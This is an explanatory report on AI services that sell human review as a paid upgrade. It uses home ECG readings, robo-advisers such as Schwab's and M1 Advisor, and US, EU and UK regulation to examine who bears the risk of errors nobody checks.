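# When human review of AI is a paid upgrade: who bears the risk of unchecked errors

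## What is being sold, and what risk is left over

Many services that used to need a professional now come in two versions. In the cheaper version, which is often free, an AI system produces the result (a portfolio, a tax return, a translated form, a reading of a medical test) and no person looks at it before the user relies on it. In the more expensive version, a person checks the result, answers questions about it, or reconsiders a decision that went against the user. This report calls these the Base tier and the Reviewed tier. Human reviewers catch some of the AI system's mistakes, so a customer who turns down the Reviewed tier saves the fee but bears a larger risk of an uncorrected mistake.

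Home heart monitoring is a useful example because one company sells AI readings both with and without human review. AliveCor, an American firm, makes pocket devices called Kardia that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. At no extra charge, software in the phone app sorts the trace into a category such as normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. For $39 more, according to AliveCor's *What is a Clinician Review?*, a cardiologist reads the same trace and either confirms the app's result or adds a different one. The report arrives within 24 hours, and within one hour on average.

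Review by a cardiologist does seem to improve accuracy. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, from 2023, compared the Kardia device's own algorithm with three cardiologists on 206 recordings, using a full 12-lead ECG as the reference. The algorithm detected 81% of the abnormal cases, and the cardiologists detected 98%. The algorithm was right in 57% of its alarms, compared with 92% for the cardiologists. But a newer AI algorithm, tested on the same recordings, detected 88% of the abnormal cases and was right in 91% of its alarms. Better software alone might therefore provide much of the accuracy the Base tier lacks here, especially by reducing false alarms.

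### Four things sold or promised as "a human"

"A human is involved" can mean at least four arrangements, and they protect the user to very different degrees.

A person can check each output before anyone uses it. The $39 cardiologist review works roughly this way, provided the user waits for the report before acting. A large advantage of checking every output is that nobody has to suspect a mistake first.

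The paid upgrade may be access to an expert on call. New members of AliveCor's most expensive plan get one phone or video consultation with a cardiologist, valued at $79 in AliveCor's *KardiaCare Plus*. An expert on call can explain, reassure and sometimes correct, but only when the user asks, and users with a wrong result that looks right have no reason to ask. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in five users with a faulty result gets in touch, and that the expert then finds the fault 60% of the time. The service would correct 12% of its errors, and at most 20% even if the expert found the fault every time.

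A human reviewer may reconsider a decision, such as a failed exam, a suspended account or a refused claim, when the user appeals. The user usually knows that something went wrong because the decision harmed them. Users don't appeal mistakes in their favour, so the reviewer never sees those, and some of the harm from other mistakes happens before the appeal.

Finally, people may oversee the system as a whole. They test it on sample cases, watch its error rates and decide whether it should be on the market, without looking at individual customers' results. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did this when it cleared the Kardia software to detect six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. AliveCor's *KardiaCare* mentions this clearance in a footnote.

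Companies usually sell checking, availability and appeals as paid upgrades, because they can give those to one customer and withhold them from another. System-level oversight is harder to sell that way. If testers find a fault and engineers fix it, everyone who runs the same software benefits, though a company can also put the better version behind a paywall, as AliveCor does. A statement that "our AI has human oversight" may therefore be true of a Base tier in which no person will ever see the individual customer's result.

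### Residual risk

Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after all the checks have done their work. For a single user:

**expected loss = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per error − compensation**

The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds and corrects, so it is zero when there is no reviewer. Compensation is the average amount the user can expect to recover from the provider or anyone else. It shifts the loss to whoever pays it but doesn't change the number of errors. The formula is crude because it assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one and that large losses are as easy to catch as small ones.

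In an invented example, a service has 100,000 users and its AI gets 4% of cases wrong. Each error costs the user $500 on average, and users receive no compensation. A human review costs $60 and catches 60% of errors. The expected loss per user is $20 without review and $8 with it. The review therefore saves the average user $12 but costs five times that, so declining it is the rational choice. If everyone declines, 4,000 people lose an average of $500 each, or $2.0 million in total, while the other 96,000 lose nothing and save the $60 fee.

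Those two results are consistent, but a seller can use one to truthfully say that most people don't need the upgrade, and a critic can use the other to point to 4,000 people whom a reviewer might have helped.

| Who decides | Loss per error | Expected loss without review | Expected loss with review | Saving | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | $500 | $20 | $8 | $12 | $60 |
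| User with $5,000 at stake | $5,000 | $200 | $80 | $120 | $60 |
| Firm that must pay users' losses | $500 | $20 | $8 | $12 | $10 |

With these numbers, the break-even point is a stake of $2,500, so a user with $5,000 at stake should buy the review. This fits the benign account of tiers, in which people with a lot to lose pay for checking and everyone else avoids paying for something they don't need.

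A $500 loss hurts a poor user more, since it may be the rent money. Suppose someone has $600 to spare, and each halving of that money hurts as much as the last (the logarithmic utility that economists often assume). The review is then worth about $23 to this person, nearly twice its value on a plain dollar count. But it costs $60, which is also harder for a poor user to give up. The poor user therefore values the protection more than the average user does, but is still sensible to go without it. This changes only if the first loss causes others. If a missed rent payment leads to an eviction and the error ends up costing $3,000, the review saves $72 on average and is worth buying, provided the user can find the $60.

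If the firm instead has to pay for the errors, and can review a case for $10, its own cost without the mark-up, it will review every case, because doing so costs $1.0 million and prevents $1.2 million of losses. The technology and the error rate are the same as before, but the decision now belongs to the party that can check most cheaply and that bears the losses if it doesn't.

Such a firm could do better still by reviewing only the cases where errors are likely, which is called escalation. If its software flags a fifth of the cases and these contain three quarters of the errors, reviewing them costs $200,000 and prevents $900,000 of losses. Medical screening already works this way. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* describes the SAFER feasibility study, in which 2,141 people recorded more than 162,000 ECGs at home. Whether a cardiologist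 reviewed a person's traces depended on the traces themselves, not on payment. An algorithm found nothing abnormal for 603 people, a nurse set aside another 1,348, and the remaining 190, about 9%, had traces that went on to a cardiologist.

AliveCor also offers escalation, but only through a $199-a-year membership, which automatically sends abnormal recordings to a cardiologist. The company gives the limit as the first 20 such recordings in one note and the first 30 in another. For everyone else, AliveCor states in its terms that the service is not meant to automatically alert patients or health professionals to serious conditions. A non-member with a worrying trace gets a label on a screen and has to decide what to do about it.

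### Why sellers split the product

Part of the reason is that a cardiologist's time is expensive. But economists have known for decades that a seller with market power also has a motive to keep the cheap version from being too good.

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, considered a monopolist whose customers differ in how much they care about quality, and who cannot tell one customer from another. Say there are two kinds, the keen and the indifferent. The seller would like to give each the quality that suits them and charge each the most they would pay. That fails, because the keen buyers look at the cheap version, see a bargain and take it. The seller can cut the price of the good version to win them back, or can make the cheap version worse. Mussa and Rosen showed that making it somewhat worse always pays. A small cut in its quality loses almost nothing on the indifferent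 buyers, and it lets the seller charge every keen buyer more. In their two-type case the monopolist sets the low quality so that

**marginal cost of quality = θ₁ − (n₂ / n₁) × (θ₂ − θ₁)**

where θ₁ and θ₂ are what an extra unit of quality is worth to an indifferent and a keen buyer, and n₁ and n₂ are how many there are of each. Under competition the marginal cost would simply equal θ₁, so everything after the minus sign is degradation.

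Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra unit of quality is worth $10 to indifferent buyers and $14 to keen ones, and that the marginal cost in dollars equals the number of units already supplied. Under competition, indifferent buyers get 10 units. A monopolist facing equal numbers of each kind gives them 6. If there are five keen buyers for every two indifferent ones, it drops the cheap version entirely. Keen buyers get their full 14 units in every case. The monopolist reduces quality only at the bottom of the range, so that it can charge more at the top.

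In that model, worse products are cheaper to make. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, instead studied manufacturers who make the good version and then spoil some of it. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives the example of Sharp, which sold two versions of a DVD player and made the worse one just by hiding the control for a feature. Deneckere and McAfee found that selling a damaged version can leave everyone better off. If the seller could offer only the full version at the full price, some buyers would get nothing, and those buyers are better off with the damaged version.

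Degrading a software product costs almost nothing. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, model a seller who pays once to develop the best version and can then copy or degrade it for free. The efficient outcome is for everyone to get the best version, since that costs no more. The monopolist instead sells degraded copies to the lower end of the market and invests too little in the best version. In the model, forbidding the seller to offer several versions gets the undamaged product to more buyers, but it also gives the seller less reason to make that product good and may leave some buyers unserved.

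Each theory applies to a different part of the heart monitor service. According to AliveCor's *Medical-grade EKG results*, the free analysis detects three kinds of arrhythmia, while members get a version that detects six and leaves fewer traces unclassified. Running the better algorithm on one more trace must cost next to nothing, so keeping it from non-members looks like a damaged good (though membership fees may well have paid for its development). Each cardiologist's reading, however, takes a doctor's time. Complaints about tiered AI often treat the two upgrades as one, but giving everyone the better software would cost far less than giving everyone the doctor. Chatbots have the same split. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, describes a ladder from free users through paying ones to insiders with early access to the strongest models. Where paying customers get both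 a better model and a human reviewer, comparing their results with those of free users can't show what the reviewer contributed.

All of this assumes that buyers can judge quality, but they can't for much expert work, even afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods. A transcript is easier to check. Rev's *Human Transcription Services* offers one from $1.99 a minute with 99% accuracy guaranteed, and a doubtful customer can play the recording and count the mistakes. But a patient who is told that a heart trace is normal, and who stays well, never learns whether the reading was right. One who falls ill usually can't tell whether a more careful reader would have noticed a problem.

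A reviewer who glances at a trace for ten seconds and one who studies it for ten minutes can return the same one-line report for the same fee, and the customer cannot reward the more careful one. This weakens the usual pressure on a seller to do good work. Experts also disagree in good faith. In the SAFER study, two cardiologists worked from the same 15,258 recordings, and one assigned diagnoses to 1,996 of them and the other to 4,411. The Base tier is also hard to judge, because the user needs the error rate to do the calculation in the table. AliveCor's page about reviews lists the price and turnaround time but gives no error rate for the app or the doctors.

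### Who can carry the loss

The user bears the risk of unchecked errors by default, often without knowing that an error occurred. Anyone else bears it only if they have promised to pay or the law requires them to.

The provider pays if it has given a guarantee, or if a court or regulator holds it responsible. A professional who signs off a result may have to answer for it personally, and the state can revoke their licence. The provider and the professional can belong to separate organisations. AliveCor's reviewing cardiologists, for example, work for an independent medical group affiliated with the company, and AliveCor states that it does not provide medical services. An insurer may pay on behalf of any of these parties, as when a health insurer covers treatment for a stroke that nobody foresaw, and will recover the money from everyone's premiums. Some losses fall on people who were never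 customers, such as the child of a parent who misread a translated medicine label, or the taxpayers who fund an emergency ward.

This affects the formula because each party counts only its own share of the loss. A user who expects the health insurer to pay the bill has less reason to spend $60 on a check, and a firm whose terms leave the loss with the user has less reason to spend $10. Both can act sensibly and still leave the total loss higher than necessary.

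### A privilege of the wealthy, or better than nothing

Allison Pugh, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, observed and interviewed more than 100 people whose work depends on personal contact, including therapists, teachers and doctors. In *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, she described three possible futures to Eisenberg. In the first, machines take the easy cases and pass the hard ones to people. In the second, machines do the thinking and people do the feeling. The third is an inequality model in which "low-income people get the bot and wealthy people get the person." Pugh likes none of them. Her objection goes beyond error rates, because she thinks being seen by another person has a value of its own that better software could not supply.

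In *Analog Privilege*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2024) calls the advantage at the top "analog privilege", the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal human treatment instead. *The Future is Analog (If You Can Afford It)* (Lévesque, 2024) describes one example, Meta's cross-check programme. Prominent users got up to four layers of human review before the company removed a post, and the post stayed up in the meantime, while ordinary users faced immediate automated removal. The prominent users got human review because they were famous, whereas people get a cardiologist by paying, and Lévesque notes that the two kinds of privilege need not go together.

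The reply is that most people on the Base tier would never have had a person's help anyway. In some US states more than 80% of poor litigants have no lawyer, according to figures that Lévesque herself cites, and legal software may widen their access to the courts. *AI's Privilege Expansion*, an enthusiastic newsletter from Digital Native, gives the example of a chatbot that explained a Robert Frost poem for free, which might otherwise have taken an expensive college course. Jessica Grose, a New York Times columnist, often hears AI tutors and therapy chatbots defended in the same way, as "better than nothing". In a passage reprinted in IPK's *Human Interaction Is Now a Luxury Good*, she answers that people accept this too easily, without considering what is lost when everyday human contact is cut out.

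The claim that an unreviewed AI service is better than nothing can be false in a couple of ways. A wrong "normal" result may keep someone from seeing a doctor they would otherwise have seen, which leaves them worse off than if they had never bought the device. A school or clinic may also use the cheap service as an excuse to stop paying for a person to do the work, in which case the alternative to the service was that person. Evidence on outcomes is needed for each service to determine whether either happens often enough to outweigh the benefits.

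The defence that unreviewed AI is better than nothing fails where people cannot decline it. In 2013 Michigan began using an automated system to look for fraud in unemployment insurance. According to The Nation's *We All Hate AI*, the system accused more than 60,000 people over two years, with no human review, and the state demanded repayments that were regularly between $10,000 and $50,000. The state's auditor general later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. By then, thousands of people who would have been much better off without the system had been arrested, evicted or bankrupted.

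Lévesque distinguishes beneficial systems, which harm people by leaving them out, from detrimental ones, which harm the people they include. The analog-privilege argument seems strongest for detrimental systems. Most tiered products are beneficial, and the complaint about them is more about how people fare relative to each other. By Lévesque's figures, 95% of landlords in Washington, D.C., have lawyers, compared with 10% of tenants. A tenant with a free legal chatbot may well be better off than one with no help, but still face a landlord with a lawyer.

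## Schwab's free robo-adviser and the rules for automated investment advice

Investment firms have sold automated advice, with and without access to a person, for more than a decade, so it has a longer record than most tiered AI services. A robo-adviser asks new clients about their goals, their time horizon and how much loss they could tolerate. An algorithm uses the answers to pick a portfolio, usually a mix of exchange-traded funds (low-cost funds that trade like shares), and then buys and sells to keep the mix on target. A hybrid robo-adviser adds access to a human planner, often one with the Certified Financial Planner qualification. The planner draws up a plan and answers questions but doesn't usually check each purchase the algorithm makes.

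### What access to a planner costs

Fidelity has the lowest entry point of four large American providers. It charges no advisory fee on robo-adviser accounts under $25,000. At $25,000, the fee becomes 0.35% a year, or $87.50, and the client can book unlimited calls with an adviser. Clients can't choose their tier, because it depends on the account balance. The calls don't cover retirement income planning, which many older clients would want.

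Vanguard's planner service costs about 0.30% a year, according to Vanguard's *Frequently asked questions*, and requires $50,000, or $250,000 if all the money is in a workplace retirement plan. Vanguard charges about 0.15% for the robo-adviser alone. Betterment charges 0.25% without a planner and 0.65% with one, and requires $100,000 for the service with a planner. Schwab charges no advisory fee for its robo-adviser, which has a $5,000 minimum, but its wealth advisory service starts at 0.80% and requires $500,000.

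| Service with a planner | Minimum | Yearly fee on $50,000 | On $100,000 | On $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity Go | $25,000 | $175 | $350 | $1,750 |
| Vanguard Personal Advisor | $50,000 | $150 | $300 | $1,500 |
| Betterment Premium | $100,000 | Not available | $650 | $3,250 |
| Schwab Wealth Advisory | $500,000 | Not available | Not available | $4,000 |

These fees cover both portfolio management and the planner. On $100,000, the planner accounts for $400 of Betterment's $650 and roughly half of Vanguard's $300. Schwab's service comes with a dedicated adviser and a team of specialists, so it isn't quite the same product as the others.

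Someone with $10,000 in savings can't get ongoing access to a planner from any of the four. Vanguard sells single consultations for $250, though not everyone is eligible. An employer may cover the fee, which would otherwise take 2.5% of this person's savings.

Published comparisons are an unreliable guide to these services and their fees. In April 2026, Bankrate still listed a $30-a-month Schwab planner service that Schwab had been due to close by the end of March. NerdWallet's *Vanguard Personal Advisor Review 2024* (2024) gives the fee for Betterment's planner tier as 0.40%, which is now only the surcharge on top of the basic 0.25%. Comparisons put Vanguard's fee anywhere from 0.30% to 0.40%, partly because some quote it before Vanguard subtracts what it earns from the funds in a client's portfolio.

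### The planner who cost $30 a month

Schwab's Intelligent Portfolios Premium, which has since closed, charged a flat fee that took a larger share of smaller accounts. In 2019, Schwab set the price at $300 to join and $30 a month after that, with a $25,000 minimum. The monthly fee comes to $360 a year, which is 1.44% of a $25,000 account, 0.36% of a $100,000 account and 0.07% of a $500,000 account. With the joining fee, a client with the minimum balance paid 2.64% in the first year.

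Before 2019, Schwab charged 0.28% of the client's assets for much the same service. At that rate, the client with $25,000 would have paid $70 a year and the client with $500,000 would have paid $1,400. The flat fee made the planner about five times as expensive for the first client and about three quarters cheaper for the second. Anyone with less than about $129,000 paid more under the flat fee.

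Percentage fees avoid this problem but bring in little from small accounts. A 0.30% fee on $10,000 is only $30 a year, while an hour with a planner costs the firm about the same for any client. Firms that charge a percentage therefore tend to set a minimum balance, and people below it can't buy access to the planner. Betterment also charges a flat fee of $5 a month for balances under $24,000 on Betterment Digital, its service without a planner. That is 3% a year on $2,000, though clients who deposit at least $200 a month pay the usual 0.25% instead.

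InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025) reported that Schwab decided in December 2025 to close Premium. JPMorgan, UBS and U.S. Bank had also pulled out of robo-advice. Schwab said it was closing the service because it now had other ways to give clients financial planning. David Goldstone, who researches robo-advisers at Condor Capital, said in The Daily Upside's *Schwab Scraps its Premium Robo Advisor Platform* that Schwab had to hire more planners as Premium gained clients, but could expand the automated tier without doing so.

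In InvestmentNews' *Schwab's decision to shut down Intelligent Portfolios Premium analyzed* (2026), Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces, who both work in the advice business, argue that the service misjudged what people pay for. They say clients want a lasting relationship with one adviser, which half-hour calls with whoever is free can't provide. They doubt anyone will find a way to serve the "missing middle", people who want real advice but can't afford a conventional adviser's fee, which is often 1% of assets.

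Vanguard is a counterexample. According to Vanguard (2026), its planner service held $456 billion in June 2026, nearly fifteen times the $31 billion in its robo-adviser. Those totals measure assets rather than the number of clients, and richer clients are more likely to qualify for a planner. Still, a cheap hybrid service can evidently last if the firm is large enough and also sells the funds. Vanguard's chief executive, Salim Ramji, has complained, while promoting the company's own advice service, that advice "is increasingly becoming a luxury service".

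### How the free tier made its money

Schwab's free robo-adviser stayed open after the closure and holds more than $80 billion. It charges no advisory fee and instead earns much of its money from the cash in clients' accounts.

When Schwab launched the service in March 2015, it advertised that clients would pay no advisory fees or hidden fees. The algorithm put most of a client's money into ETFs and left the rest in cash. Between 2015 and 2018, the cash share ranged from 6% to 29.4%, depending on the portfolio. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out, paid the clients some interest and kept the difference.

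Schwab's disclosures attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" that aimed for optimal returns. But Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk, according to *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers. The SEC said Schwab didn't tell clients this. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director at the time, said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make."

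In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients. About $52 million was repaid profit and interest, and $135 million was a penalty. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the findings. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how they described and marketed the robo-adviser.

In a statement excerpted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, Schwab said that it had designed the portfolios to help clients through volatile markets and had dealt with the disclosure problems years earlier. The point about volatility is a weak answer to the SEC's charge. A cautious investor may well want some cash, because it holds its value when shares fall, but the SEC was comparing portfolios with the same amount of risk.

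A rough formula shows how a free account can cost more than one with a fee:

**yearly cost of cash = share held in cash × (return on the other investments − interest on the cash)**

The table applies it to an invented $50,000 account whose other investments earn 5% a year. The first three rows use an invented interest rate of 1%. The last row uses the 3.21% that Schwab was paying in June 2026 and a 10% cash share, which is about what Goldstone says the portfolios now hold.

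| Share in cash | Interest on the cash | Cost in a year | Cost as a share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | $120 | 0.24% |
| 10% | 1% | $200 | 0.40% |
| 29.4% | 1% | $588 | 1.18% |
| 10% | 3.21% | $90 | 0.18% |

In the second row, the free account costs more than Betterment's 0.25% fee, which is $125 on this balance. In the last row it costs less, so Schwab's free tier could be a decent deal today. The comparison depends heavily on market returns. If the other investments earned 8%, the last figure would rise to 0.48%, and in a year when they lost money, the client would be better off holding cash. The table probably overstates the harm because it compares cash with riskier investments, whereas the SEC's comparison kept the risk equal.

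### Why a planner might not have helped

Schwab's cash allocation was a hidden conflict of interest, not an algorithmic mistake. The software did what the company had designed it to do, so clients would have lost money even if the error rate in the residual-risk formula had been zero. A reviewer who compared each account with its model portfolio would have found a perfect match and approved it.

A human planner would not necessarily have fixed the problem either. Schwab began offering planners in 2017, midway through the period the SEC investigated. Its 2019 comparison of the two tiers lists the same ETF portfolios and automatic rebalancing for both, with the planner as an addition. Henry-Moreland and Kitces point out that firms like Schwab could afford to run cheap planning at a loss partly because they earned a spread on those clients' cash. The cash that a planner would have had to criticise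 therefore also helped fund the planning service.

An independent planner would have had a better chance, because the cash was visible in the account and a sceptical adviser could have asked why it was there. But the most damaging evidence was in Schwab's internal analyses, which no outside planner could see. The SEC could demand them, and it says its examinations of Schwab, a form of system-level oversight, contributed to the case.

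Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a clients' class action alleging that the robo-adviser breached Schwab's duty to them, ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported. The regulator's settlement did return money to clients, more than three years after the conduct ended.

Betterment has a similar conflict. The company earns money from banks on clients' cash, and it acknowledges on its fee page that this can give it a reason to want larger cash balances. It says it limits the problem partly by aiming to keep only about 0.5% of managed portfolios in cash, a figure clients can check without talking to anyone.

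### What American law asks of every tier

The general rules on investment advice in the US, the EU and the UK all allow a firm to advise a client without any person reviewing that client's case, but they differ in what they require instead.

In the US, a registered investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in their best interest. The duty applies whether the client pays nothing or 0.80%, and whether a person or an algorithm chooses the investments. SEC staff explained how it applies to robo-advisers in February 2017 guidance, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The staff offered suggestions, since firms can meet the duty in different ways.

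The staff suggested that firms tell clients how much people are involved in managing their accounts. Their example was a firm whose employees oversee the algorithm but "may not monitor each client's account." The staff therefore treated the lack of individual review as something to disclose, and a firm that explains it clearly hasn't broken a rule by not reviewing each account.

Much of the remaining guidance concerns the questionnaire, because a robo-adviser may know nothing about a client beyond their answers. A human adviser will ask what a client means if they say they want no risk and very high returns. The staff suggested that the software could warn the client about contradictory answers or flag them for the firm to follow up. They also suggested that firms test the code before using it and periodically afterwards.

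One American rule comes close to setting a minimum standard for human contact. A robo-adviser that runs thousands of near-identical portfolios can look, legally, like an unregistered investment fund. Firms can avoid this by meeting the conditions in eCFR's *Status of investment advisory programs*, usually known as Rule 3a-4. They must manage each account according to the client's circumstances and contact the client at least once a year. Staff who know about the account must also be "reasonably available" for consultation. The rule is an optional safe harbour, and staff can be available without reviewing any of the automated advice.

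Even so, the rule limits how far a firm relying on it can charge extra for human contact. It seems to let the firm sell financial planning as an upgrade, as long as every client can reach someone who understands their account. Schwab's free clients can call licensed staff at any hour, according to NerdWallet's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review 2026* (2026), but those staff don't give personalised investment advice.

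### What examiners found in 2021

In November 2021, SEC examiners reported that many firms were falling short of these duties. Nearly every firm they had examined received a deficiency letter, which lists problems the firm is expected to fix. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) describes the findings in detail.

Many of the firms didn't test whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some based the advice on only a few pieces of information about the client. Others had too little oversight of their algorithms, which raised the risk of coding errors and faulty trades. Examiners found that some firms relying on Rule 3a-4 reserved advisory staff for clients with larger balances, and others offered only technical support. Nearly half of the firms using a separate exemption for internet advisers failed to meet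 its terms or were otherwise ineligible to register with the SEC.

More than half of the firms also had contract terms that could be inconsistent with their fiduciary duty, including clauses limiting their liability. A client who reads such a clause may believe they have no claim, never make one, and so bear the loss, even if a court would have refused to enforce the clause.

Deficiency letters are weaker evidence of harm than their name suggests, because a firm can receive one for missing paperwork. The examiners also didn't estimate how many clients had ended up in the wrong portfolio or what it cost them. But the findings show that system-level oversight was often poor in the tier where clients had little else to rely on. Some firms did much better, testing their algorithms at least quarterly and restricting who could change the code.

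Dechert, a law firm, objects that regulators are forcing automated services into rules written for human advisers. A robo-adviser's main strength is treating similar clients the same way, but examiners may read this as a failure to give individual advice. Dechert also thinks some of the expected cooperation between compliance staff and programmers is impractical. These objections may be fair for the finer points of compliance, but it's harder to excuse a firm that sells an algorithm's advice without testing whether the advice suits its clients.

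### Europe and the UK

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that gives personal advice or manages a portfolio must find out about the client's knowledge, finances and objectives, and then recommend only what suits them. A 2017 regulation made under that law adds that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment, even if software does all of it.

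The UK has recently taken a different approach for people who get no advice. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), introduced a service called targeted support, which firms have been able to offer since 6 April 2026 under the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025). A firm defines a group of consumers with a shared need and prepares a suggestion that anyone in the group can receive. CMS's *Targeted support* places the service between generic guidance and full personal advice.

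A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support* explains that firms can offer targeted support without assessing whether it suits each individual. For example, a firm might suggest a particular fund to a group of people in their forties who have a lot of money in a savings account and no investments. Some will be holding cash for a reason the firm never asked about, such as a house purchase next spring. The fund could be a bad choice for them, and neither a person nor an algorithm has to catch this.

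The firm must still follow the rules on designing financial products and the Consumer Duty, which requires it to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. The firm therefore does much of the checking when it defines the group and writes the suggestion. Whether customers gain will depend on how many would otherwise have left their savings in a poor account for years, and how many are in the same position as the person with the house purchase.

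## M1 Advisor: a fiduciary with no human adviser

M1, an investing platform based in Chicago, launched an AI adviser on 6 October 2026 that has no Reviewed tier at any price. Clients type questions into a chat window, and M1 Advisor replies with personal recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular investments. It runs on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so it can attempt questions that a robo-adviser's questionnaire doesn't cover, but it can also get them wrong in ways that are hard to predict. M1 nonetheless accepts the same fiduciary duty as any adviser registered with the SEC.

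### Price and staff

According to Cohen (2026), in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*, the service has no account minimum and no advisory fee until the end of 2027. M1 does charge $3 a month for the use of its platform, but waives this for anyone who holds at least $10,000 there on one day of the billing cycle. The fee comes to 3.6% a year on $1,000, 0.72% on $5,000 and nothing on $10,000. Anyone with less than $3,600 pays more than the 1% that a conventional human adviser often charges. (People who already invest through M1 pay the platform fee anyway, so for them the advice costs nothing extra.)

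The price after 2027 is uncertain. M1 Advisory's *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2026), the client contract from July, allowed for a future fee of up to 0.20% a year, or $20 on $10,000. The same figure appeared in a summary of the firm's brochure, but M1 told Cohen that the figure came from an early draft and no longer applies. M1 promises on its help pages to give 30 days' notice before any fee begins.

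M1 Advisory Services, the affiliate that gives the advice, reports 14 employees, none of whom performs advisory functions, on its Form ADV, the registration document that advisers file with the SEC. In its brochure, the firm says that no employee generates or modifies a client's advice and that nobody reviews accounts client by client. Staff oversee the system as a whole by testing new models before release, monitoring system logs and checking samples of past answers, but no human adviser approves an answer before the client reads it.

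M1 Advisor can't place trades or move money. The client has to enter each order, so they are the last person who can stop a mistake, and usually the only one.

### Is human time too expensive?

Brian Barnes, M1's founder and chief executive, told Cohen that "minimums exist because human time is expensive." Barnes argues that a wealth manager can't profitably serve a family with $100,000, so the industry often turns away people with less than $1 million. He says AI is cheap enough to make these minimums unnecessary.

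This goes too far as a description of the market, since Fidelity offers calls with an adviser from $25,000 and Vanguard from $50,000. But the argument is strong for smaller accounts, and even stronger when applied to checking everything a chatbot writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner's time costs $120 an hour and that checking one answer takes ten minutes. Checking every answer for a client who asks one question a week would cost $1,040 a year, or about 10% of a $10,000 account. If the software sent the planner only the riskiest 5% of answers, the cost would fall to $52. Barnes's argument therefore doesn't explain why no person checks even the riskiest answers.

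M1's advisory clients don't seem especially poor so far. The Form ADV, filed five days before the launch, lists $1.48 billion across 11,400 accounts. That is an average of about $130,000 per account, though a few large accounts may be raising that average. Barnes describes the intended customers as people in their 30s and 40s with good incomes and real savings.

### A rule that keeps people out of the advice

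M1 Advisor has no human adviser partly for legal reasons. American advisers with less than about $100 million under management normally register with a state, and larger ones register with the SEC. In 2002 the SEC created the internet adviser exemption, which lets a small online firm with clients across the country register once with the SEC instead of with many states. To qualify, the firm has to give its advice through an interactive website, using software that generates the advice from information the client supplies there.

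The original exemption let a firm advise up to 14 clients a year by other means. In March 2024 the SEC removed that allowance. It also required the website to be in working order and to serve more than one client on an ongoing basis, and gave firms until the end of March 2025 to comply. In 2021 the SEC's examiners had found widespread misuse of the exemption.

M1 Advisory relies on this exemption. Under its contract, staff may fix technical problems, explain how the algorithms work and collect feedback, but they may not write or change a recommendation. A client who receives a strange answer can ask the firm to look into it, and the firm promises to correct the problem if necessary, but the client can't get a person's advice instead. A firm that depends on the exemption also can't sell access to a human planner as an upgrade.

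A rule about which regulator supervises a firm therefore discourages a check that might protect the firm's clients. The exemption may still allow an employee to block a doubtful answer without writing a new one. M1's contract provides for human review of unusual patterns across the system, but not of individual answers before they go out.

M1 may no longer need the exemption. Its $1.48 billion is far above the usual threshold for SEC registration, and an ordinary registration would let it employ human advisers. Their absence now looks more like a business decision than a legal necessity.

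### One wrong answer about which shares to sell

Barnes told Cohen that M1 Advisor can handle questions such as "which shares should I sell to cover this tax bill?" The AI has access to what the client paid for each holding, so in principle it can compare the tax cost of each choice.

Suppose a client needs $12,000 and owns two funds, each bought for $7,000 and now worth $12,000. The client bought one three years ago and the other eight months ago. The US taxes gains on investments held for a year or less as ordinary income, at 24% for this client, and gains on older investments at 15%. Selling the older fund would cost $750 in tax, and selling the newer one $1,200. If M1 Advisor mixes up the purchase dates and recommends selling the newer fund, the client who follows that advice pays $450 more in tax.

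Many clients would never notice. A client who did would have to show that M1 had agreed to advise on this. The answer was a recommendation about investments held at M1, so the fiduciary duty covers it. But the contract states that M1 Advisory gives no tax advice and that clients should consult a tax adviser about the consequences of any recommendation. That is hard to reconcile with Barnes's example, in which the question is about the tax cost. M1 could argue that selling the newer fund was a reasonable investment decision and that the tax was the client's responsibility. The client could reply that M1's chief executive had advertised this service.

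The client would then have to show that M1 failed in its duty, which is harder than showing that the answer was wrong, because an adviser has to take proper care but doesn't guarantee to be right. A human adviser who misread a purchase date would probably look careless, but if the AI made the same mistake, M1 could point to its testing and monitoring, and to its warning that AI can produce plausible but false information. If the model got two in every hundred such questions wrong, the client might need to prove that M1 should have found the fault, or should never have let the AI answer such questions. M1 would hold most of the evidence, and arbitration gives the client less power to demand it than a court would.

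M1 could also blame the client, because the client placed the order and M1 had told them to verify any fact that mattered to the decision. The instruction is partly reasonable, since a client can look up a purchase date. But checking such facts removes much of the benefit of having an adviser, and a client who doesn't know that the date affects the tax has no reason to look it up. If the client had supplied the wrong date, M1 would have a much better defence, and the contract would let it ask the client to cover its resulting costs.

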